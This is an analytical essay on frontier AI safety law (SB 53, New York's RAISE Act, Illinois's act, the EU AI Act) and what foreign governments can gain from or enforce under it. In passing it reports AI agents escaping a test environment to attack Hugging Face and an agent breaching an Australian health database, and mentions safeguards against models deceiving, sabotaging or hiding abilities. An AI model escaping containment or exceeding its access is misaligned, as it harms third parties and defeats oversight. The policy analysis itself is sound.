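Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for biological risks, and Indonesia's health ministry discovers that the developer skipped a test. The ministry can publish its findings or question the developer, but it can't seek a penalty under SB 53, because only California's attorney general can do that.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four grounds for a penalty, which apply only to large frontier developers: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the framework. New York and Illinois have similar grounds, and Illinois also penalizes failing to have the yearly audit.

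| | Who can act | Maximum fine | Can it punish a company for breaking its own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| **New York, from 2027** | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes |
| **Illinois, from 2027** | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes, once the framework duty begins in 2028 |
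| **EU, since 2 August 2026** | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Only if the company also breaches the AI Act |

European fines can be far larger. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can use whichever limit is higher, so the percentage limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

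The AI Office can also demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Indonesia has none of these powers under European law, though Indonesians would benefit if the Office made a company fix a fault in a model it sells everywhere.

Martino Lena doubts that access is enough, because the companies still define much of what they report. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, for example, it counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but an Indonesian official who missed the disclosure could mistake a high score for proof that the model had completed every task. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of where developers make such choices, so that outsiders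 can compare them.

A foreign official who suspects a violation can alert California if it involves a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires the state to let any "member of the public" report one, and the clause doesn't limit this to Californians. California may review such a report but doesn't have to. The law also protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they take serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list foreign regulators, so an employee who went to one would need protection from some other law.

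### Could consumer or securities law reach the same text?

SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, and California has already used an older law to challenge a developer's safety claims. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

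Others can use general laws too. Three days before the state's announcement, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the same unfair competition law, although private organisations can't seek penalties under SB 53. Iowa is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law, but the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states had written to OpenAI in August to say it had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" testing environment was in fact secure or isolated.

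Many countries ban misleading statements in trade, so a consumer authority abroad could try to bring a case over a framework. It would usually have to show that the company made the statement to promote its business, that customers in the country were likely to be misled, and that local courts had jurisdiction over the company. A framework is an awkward basis for such a case because few customers read one, and a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is hard to prove false. If the company repeated the promise on a sales page for hospitals, that page would be a better basis. The American case against Facebook over facial recognition shows that consumer law can apply to a company's published promises, at least in the company's home country.

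A framework can also be useful evidence in a case brought under a different law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an incident in which an AI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Australia wouldn't need an AI law to investigate an intrusion into its own computers. If the developer's framework had described the danger of agents escaping a test, it could help show that the company knew which precautions it needed.

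Securities law protects investors rather than users. If a company sold bonds in Frankfurt while falsely claiming to guard its model weights to a certain standard, and the bonds fell after a theft, investors there might have a claim, but they would have to show that the false statement mattered to a reasonable investor. The case would be about their losses, so it might compensate them without improving the company's security. SB 53 deals with a different harm, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards its $1 billion threshold for property damage.

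### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first to reach OpenAI's "high" level for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

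OpenAI denied the violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the report it published with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxies.

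The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The critics have the better argument about timing. If a company can use its report on a new model to settle what its framework means, it can loosen a promise just when the promise becomes inconvenient. Outsiders had much less evidence about whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards, because OpenAI held the test results and the internal expert judgements.

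California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling on the complaint appears to have become public by early December. The Midas Project compared the framework with the model's report without special access, and a ministry in Jakarta could have done the same, but neither could have forced OpenAI to hand over its tests.

A similar complaint might be harder to bring now. In February, OpenAI hadn't yet published its separate Frontier Governance Framework, so the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding text. Since May, a critic has first had to show that the disputed safeguard is in the legal document.

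In September, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check this more easily than an allegation about a missing safeguard, which only someone with access to the company can check.

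### Accepting a document written for another regulator

In August 2025, a month before SB 53 became law, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to have California treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed the European Code of Practice or a similar framework, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI argued that this would avoid duplication, and that federal agencies could run tests requiring sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacked.

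The proposal would have given up much of what California gained from SB 53, though the argument about expertise is reasonable. The Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only under certain conditions, so Californians could have lost their right to the full framework. If OpenAI had signed the Code but broken it, and the AI Office had chosen not to act, California would have had no breach of its own law to pursue. A company could also have followed the Code for the models it sold in Europe and offered Californians a different model.

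California didn't adopt the idea. SB 53 and New York's law let officials accept only a federal standard, and only for incident reports. A company that chose to follow the federal standard and then violated it would also be violating state law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* goes further in one respect, because a developer that meets a designated federal standard can count as complying with "this Act", not just with the section on incidents. But the federal standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. None of the three states accepts a European document in place of its own.

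The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced as SB 3444 in February 2026, came close to OpenAI's proposal. The bill would have protected developers from liability for disasters they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. A developer with a similar protocol could have met those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency. The bill would also have accepted compliance with another state's similar framework. Because agreeing to the EU's requirements would have replaced the duty to publish, a developer could apparently have gained the protection without publishing its full protocol. The law that Illinois enacted in July has no such EU option.

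A government can make evaluation reports easier to reuse without giving up its own law. Christoph, a technology fellow at Harvard, argues for a common format in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026). Each report would state which version of the model the company tested, what access the evaluators had, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the evaluation met its own standard. Christoph warns that without a common format, a developer could end up preparing "five different packages".

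If each package cost $300,000, a company would pay $1.5 million for five. Writing one and adapting it for four other regulators at $50,000 each would cost $500,000. Christoph expects this approach to appeal most to countries that import AI, since those with their own AI industries may prefer to build up local evaluators even at a higher cost.

Even with a common format, a Japanese regulator would need the company's cooperation or a Japanese law requiring a copy of the Model Report, because companies send these reports to the AI Office. Canada's approach to forced-labour statements is a better model than OpenAI's proposal, because it lets companies reuse a foreign report but requires them to file it in Canada and meet Canadian law. A government that did the same with safety frameworks would spare companies from writing a second one and could still punish them for false statements.

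### Did New York and Illinois copy because publication is easy?

New York and Illinois are the clearest cases of de jure spread. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in both states.

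New York already had its own bill, but legislators replaced much of it with California's text and kept several of their own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They dropped a test based on the cost of training a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also reduced the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level: a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

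This is partly because developers already had frameworks online, so a duty to post the same ten topics for New York would add little work and give them little reason to object. Legislators in both states acknowledged in the laws themselves that publishing frameworks was already an "industry best practice".

New York had less reason to legislate because New Yorkers could already read everything that companies posted for California. But the New York and Illinois laws add several things that a public document can't provide. Both states will get their own incident reports and ownership statements, and their attorneys general will be able to sue. Illinois will also get an outside audit.

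Political imitation better explains the wording. A state that merely found publication convenient would have had no reason to cut its fines by 90 per cent or adopt California's definitions almost word for word. Governor Hochul wanted a law that matched California's. In Illinois, Governor Pritzker said the states had to act because Congress and the president were unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states made up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. A shared text lets them act almost like a single large regulator.

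Only two states had followed California by July 2026, although any state could have adopted the same duty at almost no cost to the companies. This is also evidence against ease of publication being the main cause. Fear of federal action may have discouraged other states. The law firm Steptoe noted soon after SB 53 passed that the federal government had threatened to act against states whose AI rules it considered burdensome.

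In Bradford's theory, a strict rule can also spread when companies that already meet it lobby to extend it to their competitors. OpenAI has moved in that direction. After the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that the added costs could protect large developers from newer rivals. OpenAI's request came too late to explain the laws in New York and Illinois, but it could help the next state that wants to copy California.

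Few countries outside the EU have imitated its AI Act. A survey by CEPA, a policy research centre in Washington, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled. However, Peru had passed two AI laws along European lines, and Norway was adopting the Act itself. South Korea borrowed the language of risk and transparency but set its maximum fine at about €21,000. The survey is probably more than a year old, since it describes Brazil's bill as newly arrived in the lower house, so some of this may have changed.

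CEPA's explanations suggest what makes a law hard for other governments to adopt. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, which even European lawyers find hard to follow. It also makes companies pay for audits and paperwork before they can sell their products. SB 53, by contrast, is short, covers a handful of companies and requires them to publish a safety framework, which most had already written.

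That contrast somewhat supports the idea that disclosure duties are easier to copy than a whole system of product regulation. But New York and Illinois also share a language, a federal constitution and many political contacts with California, while Brazil and Japan share none of these with Brussels. The evidence would be much better if a country outside the United States copied SB 53.

### What does a government lose by relying on California?

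A government that relies on other countries' laws can read the public text, but it doesn't get the private filings, can't enforce the framework, and has no say in what the framework must cover. If Indonesia wanted developers to test their safeguards in Indonesian, it could ask OpenAI to add this to its framework, but neither California nor the EU would have any duty to require it.

A government that reads a published framework harms nobody, because reading it doesn't use it up. The free-rider problem arises when every government waits for someone else to pay for the work that makes the framework reliable. Suppose a public institute could check developers' safety claims and publish the results for $5 million a year, and each of ten countries would gain $2 million a year from reading them. Together they would gain $20 million a year, so the institute would be worth funding. But a country that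 paid for it alone would lose $3 million a year, so each would prefer that another country fund it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is an exception, since Britain pays for its tests and the published results help officials elsewhere. Christoph proposes that governments coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Kenya, Singapore, the EU and the United States. Sharing the work would reduce each member's costs, but non-members could still read whatever the members published.

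Free-riding governments get some protection from other governments' enforcement. California is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI. If those changes lead to better containment of experimental models, they would protect an Australian database as well as a Californian company. But California decides which cases to bring, and its attorney general might reasonably prioritize an attack on a business in San Francisco over one on a clinic in Surabaya.

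A government that relies on a framework published for another government's law is also limited by the gaps in that law. The Next Web reports that the July attack fell outside California's rules on disclosure and enforcement. One likely reason is that most of SB 53's incident categories require serious harm, and nobody died or was injured. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. A country with its own law could have required a report of any attack on its government's computers.

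### What would stay public if California's duty disappeared?

A government that relies on SB 53 also has to consider how long the law will last. Repeal looks unlikely while California's leaders are proposing stricter rules. A federal override is a more realistic danger, because SB 53 doesn't apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". What remained would depend on how Congress wrote the override and whether New York's and Illinois's laws survived it.

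| What changes | What companies would still have to publish | Who could punish a broken framework |
|---|---|---|
| California repeals SB 53; New York and Illinois keep their laws | Full framework and transparency reports, under New York's law from January 2027 | New York's attorney general, and Illinois's from 2028 |
| Congress overrides all three states and requires no publication | Summaries under the European Code, where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | No American official under a frontier AI law; the AI Office if the company also breached the AI Act |
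| Congress overrides the states but requires a published framework | Whatever the federal law requires | Whichever authority the federal law names |
| Congress sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force | At least what the states require now | The state attorneys general, and perhaps a federal authority |

If California alone repealed its law, little would change for a reader in Jakarta. New York also requires companies to publish a framework for any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, and a company could meet that requirement with much the same document. New York's law gave foreign readers almost nothing new to read, but it makes companies more likely to keep publishing the frameworks those readers already had.

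An override that removed all three state duties would do much more damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both the full text for California and the summary for Europe. Without the state laws, OpenAI could keep sending the longer version to the AI Office and shorten the public one, or argue that no public summary was necessary. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it would have no duty to publish a framework at all. Illinois's audit summaries would also disappear.

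Companies might leave their frameworks up, since they published them before any law required it and deleting one would attract criticism. Old copies would stay in archives, but they would record only what a company had once promised. The larger loss would be the legal duty to keep those promises. General laws against misleading the public might still apply to a false claim, unless Congress overrode those as well, but a company that sincerely made a promise and later dropped it would face much less legal risk.

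Part of SB 53 could lose effect without any action by Congress, because the law doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence agency hired a company to build a model and the contract forbade publishing the risk assessment, the company might not have to publish a summary for California. SB 3444, the Illinois bill, would have stopped applying altogether once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements", even if the federal rules were weaker.

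A country that worries about losing access to the text could pass its own law requiring publication. If Japan did this and developers chose to post a full framework rather than leave the Japanese market, the document would stay online for everyone, including readers in countries with no such law. Japan would bear the cost of enforcement, which is one reason it might wait for another country to act.
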